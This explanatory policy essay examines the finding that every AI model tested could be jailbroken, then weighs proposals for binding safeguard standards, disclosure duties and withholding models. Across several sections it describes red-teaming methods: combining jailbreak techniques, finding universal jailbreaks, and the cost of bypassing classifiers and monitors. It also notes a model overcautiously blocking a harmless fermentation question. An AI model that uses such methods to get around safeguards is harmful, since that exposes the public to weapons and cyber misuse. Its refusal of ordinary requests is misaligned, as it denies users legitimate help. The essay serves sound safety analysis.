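# Policy conclusions drawn from the finding that every tested AI model could be jailbroken

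## What the testers found and how far the finding reaches

Companies that develop large AI models try to stop people from using them to make weapons, break into computer networks or do other serious harm. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to give help that its developer meant to block. In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that its staff had found jailbreaks for every system whose safeguards they had tested. People who accept that result have drawn different policy conclusions from it, ranging from new legal duties on AI developers to controls on the sale of synthetic DNA. Which of these conclusions holds up depends a good deal on what the testers did and what they counted as success.

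### How safeguards work

The tested models are large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to answer questions, write software and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer. A model stores what it has learned in a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. Some of that knowledge is dangerous, so developers add safeguards, which are technical measures meant to stop users from getting harmful help.

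The most familiar safeguard is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline malicious requests. Developers also use classifiers, smaller AI systems that scan conversations and block requests or answers they classify as dangerous. They monitor accounts so they can ban customers who keep asking for forbidden help, and they may pay outsiders who report ways around the defences.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a family of three models released in July 2026, explains how such measures fit together. The models have learned to refuse harmful requests. While Sol, the most capable of the three, is writing an answer, a classifier checks the model's internal activity. If that activity looks like the start of something harmful, the system stops sending text to the user until a second check clears or blocks it. A separate fast classifier sorts conversations by topic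 and sends anything that touches biology, chemistry or cybersecurity to a slower monitor, which matches the answer to a category in OpenAI's catalogue of threats and blocks it if it is high-risk. Accounts that cross set thresholds go to deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. In a test on deliberately difficult cases, the monitoring caught 94.8% of the high-risk material in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity.

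A jailbreak that draws one alarming reply out of a chatbot is of little use to someone planning a real attack, because the work takes many exchanges with the model. Testers therefore look for universal jailbreaks, each of which works across a wide range of forbidden requests to a given model. Xander Davies of AISI, in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), compared a universal jailbreak to a recipe that repeatedly yields harmful and accurate information. OpenAI says it concentrates on them in cybersecurity because useful help with an attack takes dozens to hundreds of turns, and an attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each turn would have to put in steeply increasing effort and would get worse results.

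All of this assumes that the developer controls access to the model. That is true of a closed model, which runs only on servers the developer controls or authorises. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the parameters, so anyone can run and alter a copy. AISI notes that a person who holds the weights can cheaply remove the trained-in refusals and switch off any classifiers, and that the developer cannot patch copies it no longer hosts.

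### What AISI did

AISI began evaluating frontier models, the most capable at the time of their release, in November 2023. Its first technical post, in May 2024, covered how well safeguards worked as well as the models' skills in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. AISI kept most of its results within government and the AI companies until the Trends Report, which drew on two years of work with more than thirty systems.

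AISI's testers used red-teaming, which means testing a system by attacking it with permission from its developer or a government. They posed as attackers and tried to extract answers that broke the developer's policies. They had more access than an ordinary customer. For tests of its biosecurity safeguards, OpenAI says it gave the team unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the model with certain guardrails removed, internal policy guidance on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the monitoring models. OpenAI also switched off some defences so that the team could probe others one at a time. The team included both red-teamers and biosecurity specialists. The time the team took to find a jailbreak is therefore a poor estimate of how long an outsider would need.

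AISI reports that its jailbreaks reliably drew out forbidden answers, and that these were nearly as accurate as the ones an unprotected model of similar ability would give. This is a demanding standard for success, because some jailbreaks get a model to comply but leave it muddled. AISI's best-known comparison uses a looser standard. Testers recorded how long an expert took to find a universal attack that produced a high rate of compliance, and *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that compliance "does not capture whether information is accurate or accessible to a novice".

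AISI compared two unnamed leading systems released six months apart. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply an already public vulnerability on the earlier system. The later system took more than seven hours of expert effort and required a new universal jailbreak. The two attacks performed about equally well.

The UK government's press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) called this a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations". The phrase suggests a trend, but the data cover only one pair of anonymous systems. Some of the gap could come from comparing a less careful developer with a more careful one, since Davies reported a roughly tenfold difference between two developers' recent models, which had no similar gap in age. AISI names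 plausible causes of real progress (new training methods, added real-time monitoring, and more work on finding and fixing universal jailbreaks), so the direction seems right, but the fortyfold figure does not measure how fast safeguards in general are improving.

### Why some systems take longer to break

AISI describes the variation in its report, and Davies put approximate times on it.

| Comparison | Quicker to break | Slower to break | Ratio |
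|---|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours | about 40 |
| Recent models from two developers, biological misuse | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours | about 10 |
| One model, other harmful topics against biological misuse | about 10 minutes | about 5 hours | about 30 |

The last row explains much of the confusion in public discussion. A developer can truthfully report strong defences for a new model while people post harmful output from it on social media the same day, because the defences cover only a narrow band of requests. Even within a guarded topic, AISI found that the model answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak. Access to the weights also matters. FAR.AI, the research organisation that hosted the talk, summarises Davies as finding open-weight models fifteen times easier to compromise than closed ones.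 But AISI observed that attack times for open-weight models were similar to those for the less well-defended closed systems, so keeping a model closed helps only if its developer uses that control to defend it.

More capable models were only slightly better at resisting attacks in a public competition that AISI ran with Gray Swan AI, a security company, in which people attacked many models. Davies recalled that people in the field once expected cleverer models to resist better, and one might expect a cleverer model to see through more tricks. The testers plotted each model's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, against how well it withstood the competition's attacks. The R², which is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with another accounts for, was 0.097, so differences in capability accounted for just under a tenth of the differences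 in robustness. The slope was positive, and Davies acknowledged that more capable models tended to do a bit better, but the effect was nowhere near large enough to produce a fortyfold change.

AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on the effort and resources developers put into building, testing and deploying them. The weak correlation alone would not establish that, since it only rules out one rival explanation, and AISI did not plot spending against robustness in the same way. The within-model comparison is better evidence. A request about pathogens took thirty times longer to unlock than one about fraud on the same model, so capability cannot explain the gap, and the obvious difference is where the developer had built its defences. But AISI also notes that topics with few innocent uses are easier to block without annoying legitimate customers, so biology's stronger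 safeguards may be partly due to the subject as well as the effort. A developer that spent as much on cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions, might end up with weaker safeguards.

### The record since December 2025

In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. This complicates the use of expert hours to measure how well a system is defended, a measure Davies had already called "a pretty rough metric". If a machine searches for jailbreaks, an attack that would take experts many hours may no longer be expensive.

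AISI's next results came from a cybersecurity test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, reported by the technology news site The Decoder. In six hours of work, the testers developed a universal jailbreak that succeeded on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acts over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify the final set-up because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem. Although the safeguards failed, six hours is probably an improvement. Davies's earlier figure for topics outside biology was about ten minutes, though for a different test and an unnamed model, so developers seem to have extended serious protection to a second field.

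The tests of GPT-5.6 are the most fully documented. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks and tried the best one on CyberGym, a collection of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, against 83.6% for Sol without a jailbreak, so the attack barely reduced the model's skill. With the safeguards on, the same attack succeeded 10% of the time at first and 0% after OpenAI repaired them. Four private red-teaming firms also tested the system for over a month, and OpenAI says that before launch it mitigated everything they found.

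AISI found universal jailbreaks in the cyber domain in every round of testing, often within hours. Some of them allowed the model to carry out long tasks, such as discovering vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and did not appear to reduce its abilities. OpenAI had given the testers the exact wording of its policies, the monitor's reasoning and live feedback on what the classifiers had flagged, none of which a real attacker would see. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks that AISI reported. AISI expects further red-teaming to find similar ones, and OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks are likely to exist for any model. Their agreement is stronger evidence than either's view alone because they have opposite interests in the answer.

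Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 may be an exception. Anthropic said on 30 June 2026 that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for it. This is weaker evidence than a tester's report of finding one, because a developer may not know of every jailbreak, and it is unclear from the statement how hard anyone had looked. AISI's list of posts up to 26 October 2026 includes none about a jailbreak test of Fable 5.

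The evidence on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, also leaves open whether it has a universal jailbreak. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI calls Astra significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, citing internal and external testing. It reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests on the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. That is a large gain, but it measures the average performance of refusal training against a fixed set of attacks, and a universal jailbreak requires only one method that works. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, later completed AISI's hardest simulated network attack, the successor in just over five hours. Those tests ran without the usual safeguards, so they measured the capabilities a jailbreak would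 unlock rather than how hard one would be to find.

"Every system tested" therefore still describes AISI's published results accurately. No post on AISI's list announces a system that its testers failed to jailbreak, and both detailed tests since December 2025 ended in universal jailbreaks. But AISI had not published a second Trends Report by late October 2026, so it had not renewed the claim for the newest models. Extending the claim to Fable 5 or Astra is a forecast, though a reasonable one given AISI's past results.

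### How far the result goes

AISI showed that a skilled team, usually with inside information and with hours to work, could jailbreak every system it attacked. The report does not give the number of those systems. The figure of thirty or more covers all of AISI's evaluations, and the institute did not apply every method in every domain. AISI has published no failed attempt, but that does not prove that nobody could build a model that resists. Davies expects the attacks to keep succeeding for some time, because his team developed more sophisticated ones each time the defenders improved.

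AISI did not show that a novice could do the same, and it expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a comparable attack. But copying a published jailbreak takes much less skill than inventing one, and the ten-minute break relied on a vulnerability that was already public. A system's exposure to unskilled users therefore depends on whether working jailbreaks circulate and how quickly the developer blocks them, and the time an expert needs to develop an attack doesn't measure either.

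The tests also do not show that the answers would be enough to cause harm. A person with a correct laboratory procedure still has to carry it out, and AISI has studied separately how much models help novices with that. The government's press release says that the report does not assess real-world risk and is not meant to recommend policy. Developers have begun to distinguish in their own practice between bypassing a model's safeguards and gaining the ability to cause harm. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes a draft scale from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The scale rates a jailbreak from zero to three on each of four measures: how much capability it adds, how many kinds of task it covers, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. Added capability counts most, and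 a jailbreak that bypasses the safeguards completely still scores zero on that measure if it gives an attacker nothing beyond what existing tools offer.

Models that can all be jailbroken may still differ in how well they resist attack. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had withstood its attacks, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300. AISI broke Sol in every round, but with far more inside knowledge than an outsider would have. The two results are compatible, and they show how much a model's test result can depend on who attacks it and with what access.

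People who start from AISI's result have argued for five policies. Some would make safeguards a legal duty, so that the least careful developers have to match the most careful. Others would withhold a dangerous model from the public for as long as testers can jailbreak it. Others want developers to keep adding imperfect layers of defence until an attack takes more time and skill than most attackers have. Some would stop treating closed models as safer than open-weight ones, because both kinds can be jailbroken. And some would accept that models will give dangerous help and put the main barrier at a later step, such as when a company makes DNA to order.

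## The case for binding rules on safeguards

Advocates of binding rules base their case on the unequal test results and on signs that the differences depended largely on how much work each developer had done. Adam Gleave, the chief executive of FAR.AI, thinks it is a mistake to let each company decide how much of that work to do. "AI models right now are less regulated than restaurants," he said in July 2026, and he called it "nonsense" that AI companies could regulate themselves.

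Supporters of binding rules argue that a model's resistance to jailbreaks depends on how much its developer spends on safeguards, which developers now decide for themselves. An attacker who fails with one model can try another, so the risk to the public depends on the worst-defended model that is capable enough to help. One company's spending therefore does little for the public if a competitor neglects its safeguards. They conclude that only a minimum standard that binds every developer will protect the public.

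The conclusion is a bit too strong, because a careful developer can achieve something alone. If the best-defended model is also the most capable, its safeguards keep attackers from getting the extra help that only that model can give, whatever its competitors do. A binding minimum standard would add protection against what the less capable models can do, which may be a lot.

The argument also assumes that attackers try different companies' models until one complies. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* treats this as likely but offers no data on it. Researchers at the University of Cambridge have found evidence that members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek to plan attacks. Such a group can evidently get access to several companies' models, but this doesn't establish that its members switched models because one refused.

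### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for the argument. In the summer of 2026, it ran the same attacks against four companies' flagship models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's (formerly xAI's) Grok 4.5.

The testers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, adapting most from published papers, code repositories and online forums and devising a few themselves. Techniques rarely work alone, so the testers combined them. There are more than 100 million valid combinations. A program picked 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500, favouring techniques that tend to work in practice.

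Each attack used 72 harmful requests from each of five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half the requests asked for specific technical information with little or no innocent use, and the other half stated a harmful purpose openly. An answer counted as a success only if it passed three automated graders. The first checked whether the answer really complied, the second whether it addressed the request, and the third whether it contained at least half of the harmful details on a checklist written for that request.

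The testers screened attacks in stages because running every attack on every request for all four models would have taken more than two million conversations. They first tried each attack on eight requests per field and dropped it if it failed on more than half. They tried the remaining attacks on 24 more requests, applied the same rule, and ran those that passed on all 72. An attack that succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 counted as a universal jailbreak for that model in that field.

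| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-built attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

More than three-quarters of the expert's attacks on Grok were universal in at least one field. The graders may have undercounted. FAR.AI staff labelled 600 answers by hand and found that the graders had counted 2.3% of the failures as successes but missed 23.6% of the real successes.

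The averages in the table divide the cost of the search by the number of jailbreaks it found. An attacker needs only one, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for someone who screens attacks cheaply, tests the promising ones on about a hundred requests and stops at the first that works. The estimate is roughly the price of a query, times the number of attacks tried before one succeeds, times the queries spent on each attack, with a correction for attacks that are minor variants of one another. By this method, a first universal jailbreak costs between $102 and $206 for Grok, depending on the field, and between $307 and $581 for Gemini, excluding biology. For Grok in cybersecurity, the method gives $206, while FAR.AI's announcement gave $24, which is apparently another average. Both sums are trivial, but they assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit.

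The $14,200 figure is a statistical bound. If *n* random attacks all fail, one can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3/*n*, because a higher rate would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. For 1,000 attacks the limit is 0.3%, and the testers calculated the cost of finding a jailbreak that rare. But 0.3% of 100 million combinations is 300,000, so random search alone can't rule out that many combinations work against Fable 5 and Sol. The expert's failure to find one among 500 makes this less likely.

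Biology is an important exception to the pattern. Random search found no universal jailbreak for biological requests in any of the four models, including Grok and Gemini. The expert found ten for biology on the earlier Grok 4.3 but none on Grok 4.5. These results are hard to reconcile with the announcement's claim that a $58 attack drew out harmful information "across every domain we tested", unless the claim refers to scattered answers rather than reliable ones.

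This exception supports the first step of the argument, since a company that can defend biology this well presumably could have done more for chemistry and explosives. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Gleave said developers started with biology partly because their voluntary commitments concentrated on it, and safeguards take about a year of repeated work before they are ready for customers. He also thinks biology is easier to restrict. In chemistry, international conventions already name the weapons agents, and the sensitive knowledge is about manufacturing, which has many legitimate uses. The gap between fields therefore reflects differences in both effort and subject matter.

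Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind, said the results "should not be interpreted as a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety and security", because some jailbreaks are more serious than others. He added that the company tests extensively for severe misuse and applies several layers of protection. Shah has a point about severity, because Timm and colleagues checked that answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct or would help anyone do harm. Chemistry and explosives, where Gemini did badly, were also the fields where outside experts disagreed most about whether the requests had innocent uses. But his reply doesn't explain why the same requests and attacks produced 249 universal jailbreaks on Gemini and none on two competitors' models. Anka Reuel, a computer scientist at Stanford University, said that some companies clearly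 know how to defend against at least these attacks, and asked why others don't use the same defences.

AISI broke Sol in every round of its cyber testing, despite Sol's clean score in FAR.AI's tests. The difference lies mostly in the kind of attack. FAR.AI fixed each attack in advance. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive methods, which adjust an attack after observing the result, because running such a search for every attack and request would have cost too much. They acknowledge that these methods can work particularly well against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. AISI's testers could adapt their attacks, and they had OpenAI's help. Gleave himself thinks that a determined expert can break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in weeks. Sol's score is good evidence that it resists someone who recombines known tricks, but poor evidence that it would resist a skilled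 team with time to learn from failed attempts.

### A floor made of defences that already exist

Alongside its results, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which gives some idea of what a legal minimum might require. To meet Version 1.0, a model's safeguards must prevent any known or easily discovered combination of the listed techniques from reliably obtaining usable help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Based on the July results, Fable 5 and Sol would pass, and Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro would fail.

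The standard specifies a result and leaves the method to the developer. Timm and colleagues do recommend methods, all similar to what the stronger developers already do. They advise developers to monitor the model's reasoning and internal activity as well as its final answers, put independent filters on requests and replies, train the model to rank the developer's instructions above the user's, and test combinations of techniques instead of single ones. The standard has no legal force at present, but FAR.AI suggests that governments could make it a condition of public contracts, use it to decide which models deserve closer testing, or take it as a starting point for international agreement.

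FAR.AI settled for a minimum standard because nobody has worked out how strong safeguards ought to be. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, concludes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective, compare them across models, or decide how much stronger they should become as models grow more capable. A minimum standard avoids most of that difficulty because setting one only requires knowing what other companies have already managed to do.

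A requirement to withstand known attacks also answers the objection that a law cannot require the impossible, because two companies already meet it. If every model can be jailbroken, a law requiring developers to prevent all jailbreaks would put them all in breach on the day it took effect, and regulators would have to ignore it or enforce it selectively. Matt Fredrikson, a Carnegie Mellon University computer scientist who runs the security company Gray Swan AI, told The Spokesman-Review, in *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, that everyone in the field expects guardrails to remain a challenge for some time, and that determined people can get around them, "sometimes without significant effort".

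The Minimal Standard is set low enough to be achievable. Sol meets it, yet AISI's testers still got Sol to carry out long cyber tasks. A legislature that adopted the standard would make Grok and Gemini harder to misuse but would leave the best-defended models as they are. It could raise the standard later, and Gleave has become more hopeful about how high it could go. He worked for a decade on defending AI systems against manipulation and for most of that time thought the problem unsolvable. He now believes that defenders have the advantage in one specific task, stopping a language model from giving detailed help with a harmful project over many exchanges, because for an attack to succeed, the model has to understand the harmful aim and keep helping for thousands of words without any monitor noticing. He is much less hopeful about requests that have both good and bad uses, which are common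 in cybersecurity.

### Whether a legal test would measure the right thing

Developers behave differently when a test has legal consequences. FAR.AI describes its techniques in general terms and says that weaknesses its method finds easily are also easy to patch. A developer under legal pressure could train its classifiers on the tested combinations of techniques, pass, and be little better defended against other attacks. Excluding adaptive attacks makes this worse, because a developer can prepare for a fixed list of attacks.

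Test designers have partial remedies. Scale Labs, which ranks models by how readily they produce harmful material, keeps some of its prompts private so that they cannot leak into training data. FAR.AI plans to revise its standard as attacks change. A regulator could also have a team like AISI's attack a model freely after it passed the fixed test. This would catch a developer that had prepared only for that test, but the outcome would depend on who was on the team and how much the company told them, and a company facing a fine would have a strong incentive to tell them less. AISI's findings about GPT-5.6 depended on OpenAI's cooperation, so a law that punished companies for what cooperative testing found could make the tests weaker.

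A cruder way to pass is to refuse everything. Gleave says that when he asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, the system treated this as a biology question and switched him to a less capable model. This would inconvenience a microbiologist more than it did him. A fair test therefore has to count harmless requests that the safeguards block as well as harmful ones they let through. Scale Labs scores models on both. GovAI's report recommends that companies publish both figures, broken down by type of biological risk, and offer vetted researchers a version with fewer restrictions.

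The same GovAI report notes that a company may sell one model through several products with different safeguards, so a single result for "the model" can mislead. A statute would have to deal with this, and the report recommends a separate judgement for each major way of offering the model. FAR.AI tested through the programming interfaces that developers sell to other businesses, and its results may not hold for the consumer apps.

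Some critics doubt that any rule would work. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026 and argued that "we need to look deeper than specific rules or new laws" and talk about the culture inside the companies. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, agreed about culture but argued that laws matter too, though he warned that people determined to game a rule will always find a way. These arguments are a good reason to doubt that a passing score would make a careless company careful, but they are a weaker objection to a minimum standard. A developer that games FAR.AI's test by blocking 1,500 known attacks has still blocked them, which two large companies had not done in July.

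### What voluntary promises have achieved

Companies have been making promises about misuse for several years. In July 2023 seven of them, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, promised the White House that internal and external testers would attack their models before release, with biological and cyber risks among the priorities. They also agreed to encourage outsiders to report weaknesses, for instance by offering rewards. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Google and xAI, went further. Each promised to define the level of severe risk it would consider intolerable, to explain how it would keep its models below that level, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not.

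Taken literally, the Seoul promise covers much of what advocates want from a law, but each company sets its own risk threshold and judges whether it has stayed below it. Google and xAI could therefore release models that FAR.AI jailbroke for under $300 without clearly violating anything. Neither had promised a specific level of resistance to jailbreaks or had to accept an outside assessment of the risk.

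A company can also abandon a safety commitment it made voluntarily. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but in February 2026 it rewrote its policy and dropped the pledge, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is the problem advocates of regulation describe, in which a company that would rather be careful is afraid of being careful alone. A rule that bound its competitors would remove that fear, at least for the companies the rule could reach.

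In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a new accord with President Trump that provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). An outside auditor would be an improvement on self-assessment, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

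Defenders of the voluntary approach can reply that no statute required Anthropic or OpenAI to build the safeguards that withstood FAR.AI's attacks. Timm and colleagues trace those safeguards to more than a year of work, which began when Anthropic added classifiers to one model in May 2025 and OpenAI added several layers of defence to one of its own that July. Biology supports their case even better, because all four companies kept random search from finding a universal jailbreak there. If voluntary commitments directed attention to biology, as Gleave believes, they seem to have produced something close to the common minimum standard that he wants the law to set.

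Publicity might extend that success to other fields. Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter hopes the company's new public tracker comparing models will set off a "race to the top", according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The tracker's measures include how often a model obeys malicious instructions hidden in material it is processing. Google's newest models did best, with attackers succeeding less than 3% of the time within 15 attempts. Google can evidently build strong defences when it makes them a priority.

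But hidden instructions mostly hurt the customer using the model, who will pay for protection against them, whereas misuse safeguards protect strangers. A business choosing a model gains almost nothing if the model refuses to help a terrorist, and it loses something each time the model refuses an innocent request. Competition for customers is therefore likely to produce less protection against misuse than the public would want, which is the usual economic case for regulating a product that endangers third parties. Four companies' record on biology shows that reputation and conscience can make up some of the shortfall, but the results for chemistry, explosives and cybersecurity suggest that they hadn't made up all of it by July 2026.

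### What current laws require

A legislature can require a company to publish its plans, allow inspections of its work, run tests, or reach a particular level of resistance to jailbreaks. Only the last would set the minimum standard that FAR.AI has in mind, and no American law yet sets one.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with very large amounts of computing power. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, follow that framework, and publish a report when it releases a new model. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. Companies have a reason to keep their promises modest, because they can be penalized for neglecting safeguards they promised but not for promising little. Developers must also tell the state about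 critical safety incidents, but a newly discovered jailbreak generally counts as one only if it leads to serious harm.

New York came closer to a substantive rule. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court might then have had to decide whether weak safeguards made a release unlawful. The final version dropped the prohibition and largely follows California in requiring companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's deadline for these reports is 72 hours. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

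Illinois's SB 315 will require developers to have outside auditors evaluate their safety practices, a duty that had not yet begun in July 2026. Auditors can check whether a company has done what it claims, which the public cannot do by reading its website. But if neither the law nor a regulator sets a standard for jailbreak resistance, auditors will have to use the company's own, and a company with a lax standard could pass. Compulsory audits combined with a minimum standard like FAR.AI's would be much stronger than either alone.

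The EU AI Act goes further than any of the state laws. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them by simulating attacks, and must reduce the serious risks they find as well as document them. A code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, calls for safety measures that are sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure and gives jailbreaking as an example. The European Commission's power to fine these developers began in August 2026, shortly after FAR.AI's tests. Neither the Act nor the code sets a numerical threshold, such as a maximum success rate for attacks or a minimum amount of expert time. The Commission's AI Office would therefore have to decide whether a model that can be jailbroken for $58 is sufficiently robust. Its first such decision would do more to set a minimum standard in Europe than the text has so far.

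The US federal government has no equivalent. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 calls on the government and private companies to cooperate on cybersecurity, but it sets no minimum standard for safeguards. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in August the White House announced a framework for evaluating the capabilities of frontier models but decided not to publish it. Capability evaluations measure what a model could do for an attacker, not how hard it would be for the attacker to get past the model's safeguards. If the framework does contain a standard for safeguards, outsiders cannot check it or hold a company to it.

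Gleave acknowledges that all of these laws have a limit. If every American developer adopted the best safeguards available, he told The Cognitive Revolution, the remaining risk of misuse would move to open-weight models, most of which come from China. FAR.AI's staff try to break each leading open-weight model when it comes out, and they have always succeeded within hours. They left these models off the first leaderboard while they work out a fair standard for them. A minimum based on filters and monitors makes little sense for a model whose users can switch both off. A state can regulate a foreign company that does business there, but it can do nothing about copies that people have already downloaded.

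For foreign developers, Gleave proposes common standards that countries enforce by controlling access to their markets. He finds this plausible because he thinks China mainly wants to avoid being left behind. For open-weight models, he puts more hope in removing dangerous material from the training data, as OpenAI did for its gpt-oss models. Neither measure is a general requirement yet. Until one is, a national floor protects people only to the extent that the regulated models can help an attacker more than the best open-weight models can. That protection could still be worth having, especially if the gap is large, but it falls short of the claim that a floor binding every developer would close off the weakest option.

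### A duty to receive and fix jailbreak reports

Some proposals concern what a developer does after its safeguards fail. They fit AISI's finding fairly well, because if every model will be jailbroken, it matters how soon the developer learns of each jailbreak and how quickly it acts. Landymore reported in *It's Still Ludicrously Easy to Jailbreak the Strongest AI Models* that researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel found that known jailbreaks still worked on leading models months after they were discovered.

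In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training programme MATS, wrote to xAI's safety address to report a universal jailbreak. He included redacted evidence that the jailbreak had produced step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*).

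Reporting a jailbreak to other companies is not much easier. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they run for reporting security flaws. Google says that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines, and it directs people to the feedback buttons in its products, which offer no way to describe a method and no promise of a response. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this reason because some techniques let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but researchers must first be admitted to the programme and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement bars participants from discussing jailbreaks without the company's consent, even those it has fixed. It is also unclear whether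 someone who finds an attack that works on several companies' models may warn the other companies.

Anthropic's conduct suggests that outside pressure makes companies more open to jailbreak reports. Its programme for reporting weapons-related jailbreaks is closed. But after the US government cut off access to Fable 5 over an alleged cyber jailbreak, Anthropic opened a channel where anyone can report cyber jailbreaks of the model. Those who report don't have to sign a confidentiality agreement and may tell other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that the difference between the two programmes reflects outside pressure more than the severity of the risk. This is only one case, but it supports the idea that companies would open such channels more widely if required to.

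They ask developers to accept reports year-round, publish their criteria for grading severity, let researchers describe their findings in general terms once a fix is in place, and share data on jailbreaks with each other. In the longer run they want an independent clearinghouse to take in reports, grade them consistently and notify every affected company and the relevant authorities at once. Companies would have a limited time to fix the flaw before the researcher could publish. Ordinary software has had a similar arrangement since 1988, when the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University began passing reports of security flaws to manufacturers. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that feeds reports about AI models into the same process, but it depends on companies choosing to take part.

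Barton-Cooper and Gleave address these requests to the companies, though they note that a clearinghouse would give regulators a basis for compulsory deadlines. The incentives they describe are an argument for compulsion. A developer that carefully records the dangers reported to it may be creating evidence for a future negligence suit, so not replying can be legally safer. A law could reverse that incentive by making it an offence to ignore a report and giving some protection to a company that fixes the fault in time. It could also protect researchers who test in good faith, since probing a model for harmful answers usually breaks the developer's terms of use.

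A duty of this kind has practical advantages over a minimum level of resistance. A regulator wouldn't need to define how much resistance is enough, and a company couldn't prepare by studying a fixed list of attacks. The duty would also cover the adaptive jailbreaks that FAR.AI's standard leaves out, provided that someone well-intentioned found them first. Deciding what counts as a fix is difficult, however. After OpenAI's repairs to GPT-5.6, AISI still expected to find similar jailbreaks. If a developer could meet a deadline by blocking one exact attack, similar attacks would still work, so the regulator would have to retest with variations before closing a report.

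## The case for withholding any model that can be jailbroken

A duty to repair jailbreaks lets a company keep selling its model while it fixes them. A stricter policy would keep a dangerous model from the public until its safeguards can withstand jailbreaks. The US government took a similar step in June 2026, when it restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 three days after release because of a reported jailbreak. For *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, Sy and Hudgins interviewed Amrith Ramkumar of The Wall Street Journal, who knew of no earlier case in which the government had told a leading AI company that its models were unsafe for the public and had to be shut off.

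### The administration's reasoning

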